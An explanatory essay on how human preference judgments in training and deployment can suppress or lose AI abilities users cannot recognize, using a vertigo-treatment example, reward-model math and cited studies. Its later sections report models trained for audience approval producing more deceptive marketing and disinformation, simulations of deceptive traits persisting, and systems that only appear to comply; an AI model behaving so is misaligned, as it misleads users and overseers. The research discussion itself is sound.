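# Deployment selection and the AI abilities that users cannot recognize

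## What deployment selection is and what counts as losing an ability

Deployment selection is the process by which people's choices determine which behaviors of an AI model developers keep, copy or drop. Raters pick the better of two answers, product teams pick the version to release, voters on public leaderboards pick winners, and customers pick what to keep using. The models here are large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on a vast body of it and learn to answer questions through further training.

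Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "selection pressure" to mean a force that determines which characteristics of a system thrive and which disappear. They consider gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a model's internal numbers (its weights) toward a training goal, the most salient such pressure on today's systems. Developers and users replacing models based on how they perform after release could matter more in future. Deployment selection covers both, as long as somebody's choice between outputs supplies the goal. The comparison with evolution is fairly literal. Selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation, a formula from biology that *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies to language models. In deployment selection, versions differ, successors inherit weights or outputs, and developers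 copy the winners.

But people can only choose based on what they notice. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop the room spinning whenever they roll over in bed. One answer recommends rest, plenty of water and an over-the-counter antihistamine for dizziness. Another tells them to sit on the bed, turn the head halfway to one side, lie back with the head hanging slightly over the edge, wait, turn the head the other way, wait again, roll over and sit up. The second answer looks like a folk remedy to a reader who has never heard of it, but it is the Epley maneuver, a treatment for the most common form of positional vertigo. In this condition, loose crystals have drifted into the wrong part of the inner ear, and the head turns move them out again. In one trial covered by the systematic review *Maneuvers for the treatment of benign positional paroxysmal vertigo*, all 20 treated patients were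 negative on the standard test for the condition after a week, compared with 30% of the 20 controls. *Enhancing patient care in BPPV-related residual dizziness* lists antihistamines, which the first answer recommended, among the drugs to avoid because they interfere with the brain's adjustment to the problem.

If the person has to choose on the spot, they may well choose the first answer, though a week later, having tried both, they would probably choose the second. If thousands of on-the-spot choices like this one feed into training, the model might stop offering the head turns. If it does, it may or may not still be able to describe them to someone who asks in the right way. In this example, knowledge of the maneuver would be an unrecognized ability, meaning something the model can do whose value people cannot see when they judge its output.

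### From web pages to preference data

Developers make the first choices before the model produces any text. Much of the web is junk, so they filter web text before training on it to produce a base model. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes one openly documented filter, DCLM-fastText. It is a small classifier trained to distinguish good examples from random web pages. The good examples were synthetic assistant-style exchanges and the top-scoring answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier scores every document by its resemblance to the good examples, and only the highest-scoring documents go into training.

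So the judges at this stage indirectly include forum readers who upvoted an answer they found clear. They saw a single thread, gave it the time people usually give a forum post, and didn't know they were helping to choose a model's training data. Their votes affect what the model can learn at all. The filter also rejects some good text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that many texts with a quality score of 0% are well-formed and informative. It is hard to say how far this applies to the leading companies, because they mostly don't disclose their filters.

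Developers next train the model on people's judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process at the time. OpenAI first trained the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then wrote its own responses, OpenAI scored them with a set of reward signals, and each update made higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

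Many of those signals derive from preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. The judges are paid raters or the product's own users, and their interfaces vary. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert shows several: a full conversation with an eight-point scale running from one answer to the other, two ChatGPT replies side by side, and only a thumbs up or down. Paid raters also follow detailed instructions that outsiders don't normally see.

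People who judge AI answers spend little time on each judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators working carefully took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to rank two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. A user giving a thumbs up or down presumably takes seconds. Experts are not much slower than the annotators. The 51 lawyers who judged legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) had up to 20 minutes for each evaluation but averaged about five, spending 242 hours in total on some 3,000 judgments.

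### How choices become a score

A person cannot rate each of the millions of answers a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

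Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives the formula above by assuming that each answer has a hidden positive strength p. The chance that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r then gives the formula.

Say that 80 of 100 raters choose the antihistamine answer (A) over the head turns (B). The formula returns 0.8 when exp(−(r_A − r_B)) equals 0.25, which makes the gap r_A − r_B about 1.39. Training finds this gap by adjusting the scores to reduce a penalty. For each recorded pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Starting from equal scores, the 80 votes for A widen the gap and the 20 votes for B narrow it, and these effects balance when the predicted share choosing A is 80%.

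The votes determine only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 101.39 and 100, so they don't measure whether either answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy that developers train from comparisons, not an absolute measurement. It also points out that the choice of labelers (ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems, automatic checks) determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If no rater in the pool recognizes the Epley maneuver, the data contain no evidence of its merit, and adding more raters like them would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

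The reasons behind the votes are lost too. Eighty people may have chosen A because it was shorter, because it sounded like a doctor, or because they already had antihistamines at home. Lambert writes that the single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, among other things, and is also affected by the rater's culture and the design of the interface. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that labelers make judgments under time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

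### Release, ranking, adoption and reuse

After training, a developer usually has several candidate models and has to choose one to release. At OpenAI, as of May 2025, staff ran automated tests and safety checks, and experienced model designers spent what the company calls significant time talking to each candidate. Then a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how groups of users behave when given different versions of a product. Each user saw only their own conversations, while the people deciding on the launch saw totals for thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. Their choice is also coarser than a rater's, because a candidate combines many small changes to training and they have to accept or reject the whole candidate, including abilities that never came up in the test.

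Public leaderboards also let strangers judge models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, reads two models' answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Voters can take as long as they like and do not have to check facts or run code. The site uses the votes to compute one score for each model, much as a reward model gives one score to each answer. A vote does not change any model directly, but the ranking affects a model's reputation and gives its developer a reason to prefer versions that win. Arena also sells such comparisons to companies, and Lambert notes that it reached a revenue rate of about $100 million a year within about eight months of starting to do so.

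Customers observe a model for the longest time. Over months of use, they see whether its code still runs, whether its advice worked out, what it costs and how fast it replies. Their preferences differ, and *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) gives the example of an expert who will pay more for a more capable system and a general user who prefers a cheap or quick one. Customers' decisions to stay or switch act as feedback on the whole market, because they shift revenue and so affect which models a company keeps developing. This feedback is imprecise, since a canceled subscription does not identify the answer that caused it.

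Last, developers reuse a model's outputs to train its successor. Some of the ideal responses in OpenAI's fine-tuning came from existing models. Many companies also use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate an older one (the teacher), often to get similar behavior at a lower running cost. Engineers decide which outputs to use, perhaps with an automatic filter, and nobody looks at most individual answers. Earlier judges' choices therefore affect a model that those judges never saw.

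### Ability, expression and three outcomes

An ability is what a model can do under some prompt, with some tool or after light retraining. Its expression is what the model does by default, when an ordinary user asks in an ordinary way. A chatbot that recommends antihistamines may therefore still know about head turns. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated competence from performance in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, arguing that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity. For example, a base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and still assign the highest probability to the right ending.

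Researchers call the search for such hidden abilities elicitation. Success counts as an ability only if it is reliable and comes from the model. One lucky success in fifty tries does not count, and neither does repeating the steps of the maneuver after the user has pasted them in.

"Light retraining" also needs a limit, because with enough training almost any model can learn almost anything. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable measure, which compares how fast a model relearns something with how fast a model of the same design learns it for the first time. If the relearning is much faster, the model still had some of the ability before retraining.

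We can use that yardstick to distinguish three outcomes. An ability is suppressed if it is present but the model does not show it. For example, the chatbot suggests antihistamines by default, but correctly describes the Epley maneuver when the user adds "is there a physical exercise for this?" or after a few steps of retraining on medical text. Lee and colleagues hold that training on human feedback typically suppresses unwanted abilities, discouraging their use on common inputs but leaving them intact.

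An ability is lost if nobody can recover it from the same model faster than they could teach it to a model that never had it. The chatbot would have lost the head turns if, after enough further training on other matters, no prompt brought them back and relearning them took as many examples as it would take a model that had never read about vertigo. Lee and colleagues describe a way to come close to this deliberately for dangerous knowledge. They add random noise to the weights of a model that already suppresses the knowledge, then train it on the outputs it gave before the noise was added. This restores the behavior those outputs show, but the suppressed knowledge stays largely damaged.

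An ability is not passed on if the successor lacks it, whether or not the original model kept it. A new model that starts from random weights and learns only from the chatbot's answers will learn about the antihistamines but not the Epley maneuver, even though the chatbot could have explained the maneuver if asked. Most real successors also train on web text, however, and many web pages describe the maneuver. Abilities that a model acquired in its own training and that nobody wrote down are therefore at greater risk of not being passed on.

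None of the three happens just because nobody judges an ability. Something must also work against the ability, such as the resources needed to keep it or a link to a trait that raters mark down.

### Why a user may miss quality

There is a good argument that such losses should be rare. Judging is far easier than generating, as Lambert says, and people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write it themselves. This is surely true for a great many requests. Most people can spot a bad sonnet, for example, even though few can write a good one. The argument is weaker when recognizing quality requires something the judge lacks.

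Users often fail to recognize an ability because they lack expertise. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) defines credence goods, a term from economics, as services whose quality or quantity buyers find difficult to verify. For example, to a client without legal expertise, a contract clause that protects them in a rare kind of bankruptcy looks like padding, however long they study it.

Sometimes the judge knows how to find the better answer but doesn't have time to do it. A programmer comparing two solutions could run both on a thousand awkward inputs and discover that the stranger-looking one never fails. But with five minutes and forty more pairs to judge, the programmer reads the first few lines of each and picks the one that looks like normal code.

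Some benefits appear only after the judge has decided. A study plan built on frequent self-testing may feel worse for weeks than rereading does, and help only in the exam. An expert can predict such a benefit if the method already has a track record, but if the method is new, even a skilled and patient judge cannot detect the benefit when deciding.

The contract therefore needs better-qualified judges, the code needs longer sessions or testing tools, and the study plan requires asking the user again some months later. The person with vertigo could have used any of these remedies to evaluate the maneuver, by asking a doctor, who would have recognized it, reading for half an hour, or waiting a week.

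### What would count as evidence

To show that deployment selection makes models lose abilities that users cannot recognize, a researcher must first show that raters prefer the weaker answer when the better one is unfamiliar. A test, a proof checker, a game score or a later event must confirm which answer is better, without relying on anyone's impression of quality. If raters mark down odd-looking text that is no better than plain text, they are expressing a taste, and no ability is at stake. If they pick the better answer about as often when its method is strange as when it is familiar, the claim fails.

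Training on those choices must then make the model show the ability less than it did before. The model must also show the ability less than a copy given the same amount of training on another signal, since any further training can disturb what a model already does. A model that gets better at unfamiliar but checkable work while it learns from human preferences would count against the claim.

A fall in default use is evidence that the ability is suppressed, but not that it is lost. A claim of loss requires that varied prompts and tools fail to elicit the ability, and that the model relearns it about as slowly as a model that never had it. A claim that the ability failed to pass on requires the same results in the successor. A single prompt that reliably brings the ability back refutes a claim of loss, but even a hundred failed prompts don't prove one, because the next might have worked.

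## When selection removes an ability that nobody is judging

Raters who choose antihistamines over the head turns can keep the next model from using knowledge of the inner ear, even though they aren't voting against that knowledge and most have no opinion about it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. None of them requires anyone to evaluate a particular trait. When one version of a model wins, its successor can inherit any of its traits, including those that played no part in the win.

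The evolutionary biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set out the mathematics of such correlated traits in 1983. For an ability A and a visible trait V, the average change in A over one generation is

ΔA = G_AA β_A + G_AV β_V

Each β measures how strongly success depends on that trait while the other stays fixed. G_AA is the heritable variation in the ability. G_AV is its heritable covariance with the visible trait, which is positive if versions with more of V also tend to have more of A. If nobody can judge the ability, β_A is zero and the first term disappears, so the change in the ability depends only on G_AV β_V. The equation assumes many individuals with small inherited differences, whereas AI companies compare a few versions that may differ a lot, so the predicted direction of the change is more reliable than its predicted size.

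### Drift, decline or spread

If the ability doesn't make a model worse at anything else and changes nothing that people notice, the covariance is zero and the ability is kept or lost by chance, which biologists call drift. Suppose a company has ten candidate models, three of which recommend the Epley maneuver, and picks one for unrelated reasons. It has a 30% chance of releasing a model that recommends the maneuver. Averaged over many companies, the share of models with the ability stays at 30%, but a single company can lose the ability in one step without anyone having a reason to drop it.

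An ability declines if it has a drawback that people do notice. It may make the model more expensive or slower to use. A model that tests its code before answering, for example, uses more computing power and makes the user wait. This trade-off arose in ChatGPT's model router, which decided whether to send a question to a slower reasoning model. The ability may also make an answer seem worse, as when the advice about head turns loses votes because it sounds like a folk remedy.

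An unrecognized ability can also spread if it comes with something users like. A model with detailed medical knowledge probably writes more convincing answers about ordinary colds, which raters reward, and it may learn the Epley maneuver from the same medical texts, even if no rater rewards that ability directly.

An ability can move from one case to another. For example, if computing becomes cheap enough, testing code costs almost nothing and the selection pressure against it mostly goes away.

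### How many people have to recognize the better answer

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how large a minority of informed raters has to be. Say that the head turns score 1 point higher than the antihistamines with raters who recognize what the maneuver does, and 0.5 points lower with everyone else. (Statisticians call a point on this scale a logit.) The head turns then win 73% of comparisons in the first group, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73, and 38% in the second. If a share p of the raters recognize the maneuver, the two answers tie when

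0.73p + 0.38(1 − p) = 0.5

which makes p about 35%. With only one recognizer in ten, the head turns get 41% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will score them about 0.35 points below the antihistamines.

Making the maneuver look less odd would help it more than making it much more beneficial. Even if everyone who recognized the maneuver voted for it every time, about 20% of raters would still need to recognize it, because a rater whose vertigo it would cure has one vote, the same as a rater who merely finds the other answer more professional. If the maneuver scored only 0.1 points lower with uninformed raters, 10% would be enough. Adding a sentence about loose crystals in the ear might therefore save the answer more easily than any improvement in the treatment.

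An answer that narrowly misses the threshold can still reach users if the losing version stays available. With 32% recognizers, the head turns get 49% of the votes. If a company kept selling both versions and its customers divided in that proportion, 49% of them would go on using the version that recommends the maneuver. If the company releases only the version with more votes, that share falls to zero.

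Collecting more votes makes this worse. With 1,000 votes, the slightly less popular version wins by luck about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 it wins about 2% of the time, and with 100,000 practically never. Larger tests more reliably identify the version people prefer, but preference is the wrong thing to measure here. However, product teams rarely decide a release on one type of question, so a version that recommends the head turns can still win because people like how it writes emails.

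### A market that charged for words

The clearest experiment on a costly ability is in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026 by Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues. They built markets of 20 AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its separate reasoning mode turned off. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each question. In every round, each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

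Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation." Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the payment rules, and the agents got no feedback, so none of them could have planned the results.

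In a third set of runs, which had no money, the experimenters removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. These runs show what the rewriting does by itself. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
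| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though payment did not depend on whether answers were correct. This happened because a language model multiplies five-digit numbers much better when it writes out the steps, and the steps cost money. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as high (0.78) in the runs without selection, so the link comes from the model and not from the market. In Lande and Arnold's terms, the selection gradient on tokens (β_V) was negative and the covariance between tokens and accuracy (G_AV) was positive, so accuracy had to fall.

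The surviving prompts in the first market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations," while those in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory."

The rise from 38% to 67% without selection was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting tends to produce more thorough prompts. If it does, the rewriting contributed to the gain in accuracy in the market that fined errors, and the market that charged for tokens lowered accuracy despite that tendency. Accuracy in both markets ended significantly different from accuracy in the runs without selection. Token use was higher where errors were fined than in those runs, but not significantly.

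The experiment also gives an idea of how strong drift is. Each run began with 20 founding agents. After 25 rounds of random removal, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants. When tokens cost money, the average was 1.3, and in eight of ten runs the entire final population came from a single founder, so anything else useful in the other founders' prompts was lost.

The agents could still do arithmetic, because only their prompts had evolved. The same weights scored 10% under "Silence is mandatory" and 94% under instructions to work step by step. The evolved prompts had suppressed the ability, and anyone could restore it by editing a few sentences.

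A collapse this complete is unlikely in most real markets. The experimenters chose a task with a well-known link between writing and accuracy, and a payment rule under which no customer checked a sum. A shop whose calculator was wrong nine times out of ten would soon notice. Pilgrim and colleagues make much the same point, and add that in some fields customers cannot or do not verify the work. The result carries over best to those fields.

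### Training for approval

Developers usually change a model's weights as well as its prompt, which makes it less safe to assume that a lost ability can be recovered. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model then played 20 people with invented biographies, each of whom chose between the two. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred. The other also taught it to predict what each person thought of the two versions.

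Training modestly improved Llama's sales pitches. The simulated customers preferred them to the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Real people, asked which description would make them more likely to buy, also chose the trained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The simulated customers compared only the pitches, so accuracy went almost unjudged. One trained model advertised a watch case in "soft and flexible silicone," and the customers had no way to tell that the product description never mentions that material.

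El and Zou then had GPT-4o check for several kinds of harmful content, and found more of it after training in nine of ten comparisons. The size of the effect varied widely. Disinformation in Qwen's news posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a large and consistent increase. One of the study's headline figures, a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, is a change from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches. Those two rates are averages over three rounds of checking, and in two of the rounds the trained and untrained models had identical rates. Disinformation in Llama's news posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

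The researchers repeated everything with simulated people who had an age, education and income instead of a biography. On average, deceptive marketing again rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

These mixed results are about what one would expect for a trait that nobody judges directly. Exaggeration seems to help sell watch cases to almost anyone, so accuracy in sales pitches declines, but a false casualty figure doesn't reliably make a news post more appealing. The study is weaker evidence than the market experiment in one respect. It compares trained models with untrained ones, not with copies trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from further training of any kind. It also provides little evidence about whether the models lost the ability to be accurate.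 They misbehaved despite instructions to stay truthful, so one obvious prompt did not fully restore accuracy, but about 97% of the trained Llama model's pitches still passed the check.

### What population models add

Researchers have also built mathematical models of populations of AI systems whose evaluators make mistakes. The models show which assumptions lead to the loss of a trait, but not how often this happens in practice.

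*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each AI model as a bundle of beliefs. Every belief has a test signal (how good it looks in an evaluation) and a true value, and models with better average signals leave more descendants. In the simplest version of the simulation, Eicher varied the correlation between signal and value from 0 to 1. The true value of the final population rose from about −0.03 to 0.40, while its test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. From the test scores alone, one could hardly tell whether a population's beliefs were valuable or worthless.

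Eicher's main concern is deceptive beliefs, which look good and do harm. Unrecognized abilities are the reverse, since they are valuable and look bad. If signal and value have a correlation ρ and follow a normal distribution, deceptive beliefs initially make up a share of

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

By symmetry, the formula gives the same share for valuable beliefs that look bad. At a correlation of 0.8, which would be a very good test, the share is about 10%. Eicher expects selection to quickly eliminate anything with a negative signal, so mostly leaves such beliefs out of the later simulations.

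One of those later simulations drew 10% of its starting beliefs from a deceptive group and ended with 32% deceptive beliefs. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a belief from the neutral group also counts as deceptive if its value happens to be slightly negative. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle faster and had little effect on the state they settled into. Deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved, the test kept changing, and new beliefs kept entering the population.

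*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models abilities that matter only occasionally. Copies of an agent can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A lineage that always does the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. But in a test environment that never rewards the rule, copies that follow it never reproduce, so selection favors the lineage that always does the task. Occasional judgment can therefore be enough to keep an ability, but only if it comes before the ability is gone.

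Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model some AI systems that use part of their resources to help people and others that use everything to copy themselves. If everyone benefits from the help, the helpful systems are at a disadvantage because they have fewer resources left for copying. They can survive if people preferentially restore them after failures, but below a certain accuracy in telling the two kinds apart, selection favors no helpfulness at all. This threshold resembles the 35% in the vertigo example. Telling them apart also takes effort, and the people who make that effort share its benefits with those who don't, so careful judges may themselves become rarer. Harsh penalties don't solve the problem, because with imperfect evaluation they can favor systems that only appear to comply.

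### The objection that AI systems have breeders

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from Lewontin's conditions that competition will tend to produce selfish AI agents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the conditions but doubt that it resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas biological evolution mostly makes small, random ones. Companies also borrow from each other, which mixes lines of descent. Above all, people decide which systems have successors.

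They propose domestication as the better comparison. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, and commercial competition can have a similar effect. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them.

This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is weaker for an ability that users cannot recognize. A breeder would miss such an ability, because "Man can act only on external and visible characters," as Darwin says in a remark that Boudry and Friederich themselves quote. Air safety improved in a business where failures make the news, unlike an antihistamine that leaves someone dizzy for another month.

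Two of their points count against loss, though. Engineers who know about an ability can keep it on purpose, whatever users vote for. And if companies copy from each other, an ability that one of them drops may return from a competitor's model. Neither helps with an ability that nobody knows about. Such an ability might not even come back by accident if AI systems increasingly design their own descendants, as Harris (2026) predicts in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Biological mutations, as Harris notes, are random and roughly reversible. A designer, however, has no reason to restore something it never noticed.

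The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the domestication argument is too reassuring. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Boudry quotes their main objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*: when anyone can copy and modify a model, many people do the selecting, and a platform may favor engagement even if the original company favored docility.

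Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the existing dog breeds, and varied criteria make it less likely that all AI systems end up alike. This is encouraging for the head turns. A company that sells to physiotherapists could keep a model that recommends head turns, since far more than 35% of its customers would know what they are for. But the physiotherapists need their own model, because if they use the same general chatbot as everyone else, the other users' votes will outnumber theirs.

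A second exchange, in July 2026, dealt more directly with the problem of unseen abilities. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will inevitably evaluate complex AI systems by outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders selected dogs for millennia without knowing about genetics. Potato breeders were less successful because, as Boudry and Friederich mention, new varieties often turned out poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

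## What lay users and experts can recognize

Much of what a language model does well or badly is easier to see than a dormant gene in a potato. Enough raters still have to notice it, and in the vertigo example "enough" meant about 35% of them.

Researchers have tested what people can recognize mainly by studying health advice, emotional support, fiction and programming. Only a few of these studies use a test or a later event to determine which answer is better. Most rely on expert judgment, which is a weaker standard because experts also make mistakes and have their own tastes.

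### Advice on health and safety

Lay people can be fairly good at telling accurate medical advice from inaccurate advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults fifteen short exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice on chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's fever. The advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. On average, 75% of participants agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that a piece of inaccurate advice was. Participants also trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, while a confident tone made little difference.

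The test may have been easy, though. An AI system wrote the wrong answers on request, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which ones were wrong. Most adults also know something about heartburn, and only 11% accepted the bad advice on it, compared with 36% for the headache with disturbed vision.

An older experiment, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), is less encouraging. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site, and four physicians classified its answers as accurate or inaccurate. In the main comparison, 96 lay participants read a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who wrote them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid.

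The gap between accurate and inaccurate answers is only 8 percentage points here, against 52 in Denecke and Gabarron's study. This may be partly because "inaccurate" included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe," which were doubtful but not plainly wrong. The doctors' answers are not a gold standard either, since six other physicians who compared the two sets without knowing the source found the AI's answers about as accurate. Lay participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which could explain the low score even if they were able to recognize good medicine.

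People who have lived through a problem don't necessarily recognize the best technical advice about it. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied questions from people whose partners had used technology to spy on or harass them. The researchers found 81% of answers from four chatbots inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective. Several answers recommended a VPN against spyware, but a VPN hides internet traffic from outsiders and does nothing about a program already on the phone. In a survey, 114 survivors of such abuse rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the imperfect ones.

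But the survey asked how easily people could act on the answers, and survivors knew things about this that a security expert might miss. Some said the answers were far too long or the steps cost too much. Others said a recommended step could provoke the abuser. A technically perfect answer can still be hard to use, so the equal ratings don't show that survivors overlooked the better answer.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports an audit of 50 randomly sampled conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and picked between answers from different models. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book attributed to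 a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most errors.

Knowledge of the subject affected how well users judged the model's answers. An expert on Italian comics kept challenging the model until it made something up, and recognized the fabrication. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

Twelve responses are too few to estimate an error rate (nine out of twelve is compatible with anything from just under half to about 90%), and PRISM's models are several generations old. The two bad choices are anecdotes, interesting mainly because of what participants in the same dataset said they wanted. When 1,500 of them described how an AI should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else. Someone who sincerely wants accuracy can still choose the less accurate response, because checking takes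 work. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed themselves up to 30 minutes to check each claim, while the median participant finished the entire survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes.

### Comfort and agreement

Lay readers barely notice some differences between answers that offer emotional support. Suppose someone writes that a colleague ignored them out of spite. A chatbot can sympathize with how much that hurts, agree that the colleague was spiteful, or suggest that the colleague may have been busy. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these responses soothing, endorsing and reframing.

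GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default, and as a therapist it did the opposite. The differences were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation for endorsing and reframing.

The researchers then showed 94 American adults a post with all three answers and explained what to look for. Roughly three people rated each answer. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two annotators with counseling training had both marked. They identified 86% of the soothing, but also often reported soothing where the annotators saw none. They rated the friend's answers 2.87 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the therapist's 2.78 and the default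 2.73.

With ratings this close, votes would do little to encourage or discourage reframing. Whether models kept reframing would depend mostly on drift, which is a weaker threat than active selection against it.

It is also unclear how often the therapist's answers were better. Sometimes the colleague really is spiteful, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt or behaved afterward. Even the two trained annotators had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

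### Fiction

Literary quality has no checkable outcome, but literature has the most direct comparison of expert and lay votes. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT 3.5 above poems by famous poets, and suggested that the AI's poems were easier to understand. Their study did not include expert readers.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 expert readers trained in leading American creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated lay readers. They read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. A trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, and the readers didn't know which was which.

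When the models worked only from instructions and examples, trained readers judged the human writing better and general readers judged the AI writing better. The odds ratio was 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers, where 1 means no preference and lower values favor the human writer. These ratios work out to the AI winning about 27% of comparisons with trained readers and 57% with general readers. If we put these shares into the calculation from the vertigo example, trained readers would need to make up about a quarter of the raters for the human text to win, and few general-purpose rating pools are likely to contain that many.

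Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, trained readers in 58% of comparisons and general readers in 70%. Clichés seem to explain part of the change. Trained readers had marked down text that an AI detector could identify, and the density of clichés accounted for about a sixth of that penalty. After ChatGPT's extra training, clichés accounted for almost none of it. General readers had not penalized detectable text.

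This second result is evidence against the simple view that the public selects for bad writing. General readers did not object to the clichéd version, but they preferred the improved one, as trained readers did. A developer who followed their votes would therefore have chosen the version that experts favored, even though the public disagreed with experts about how AI writing compared with human writing.

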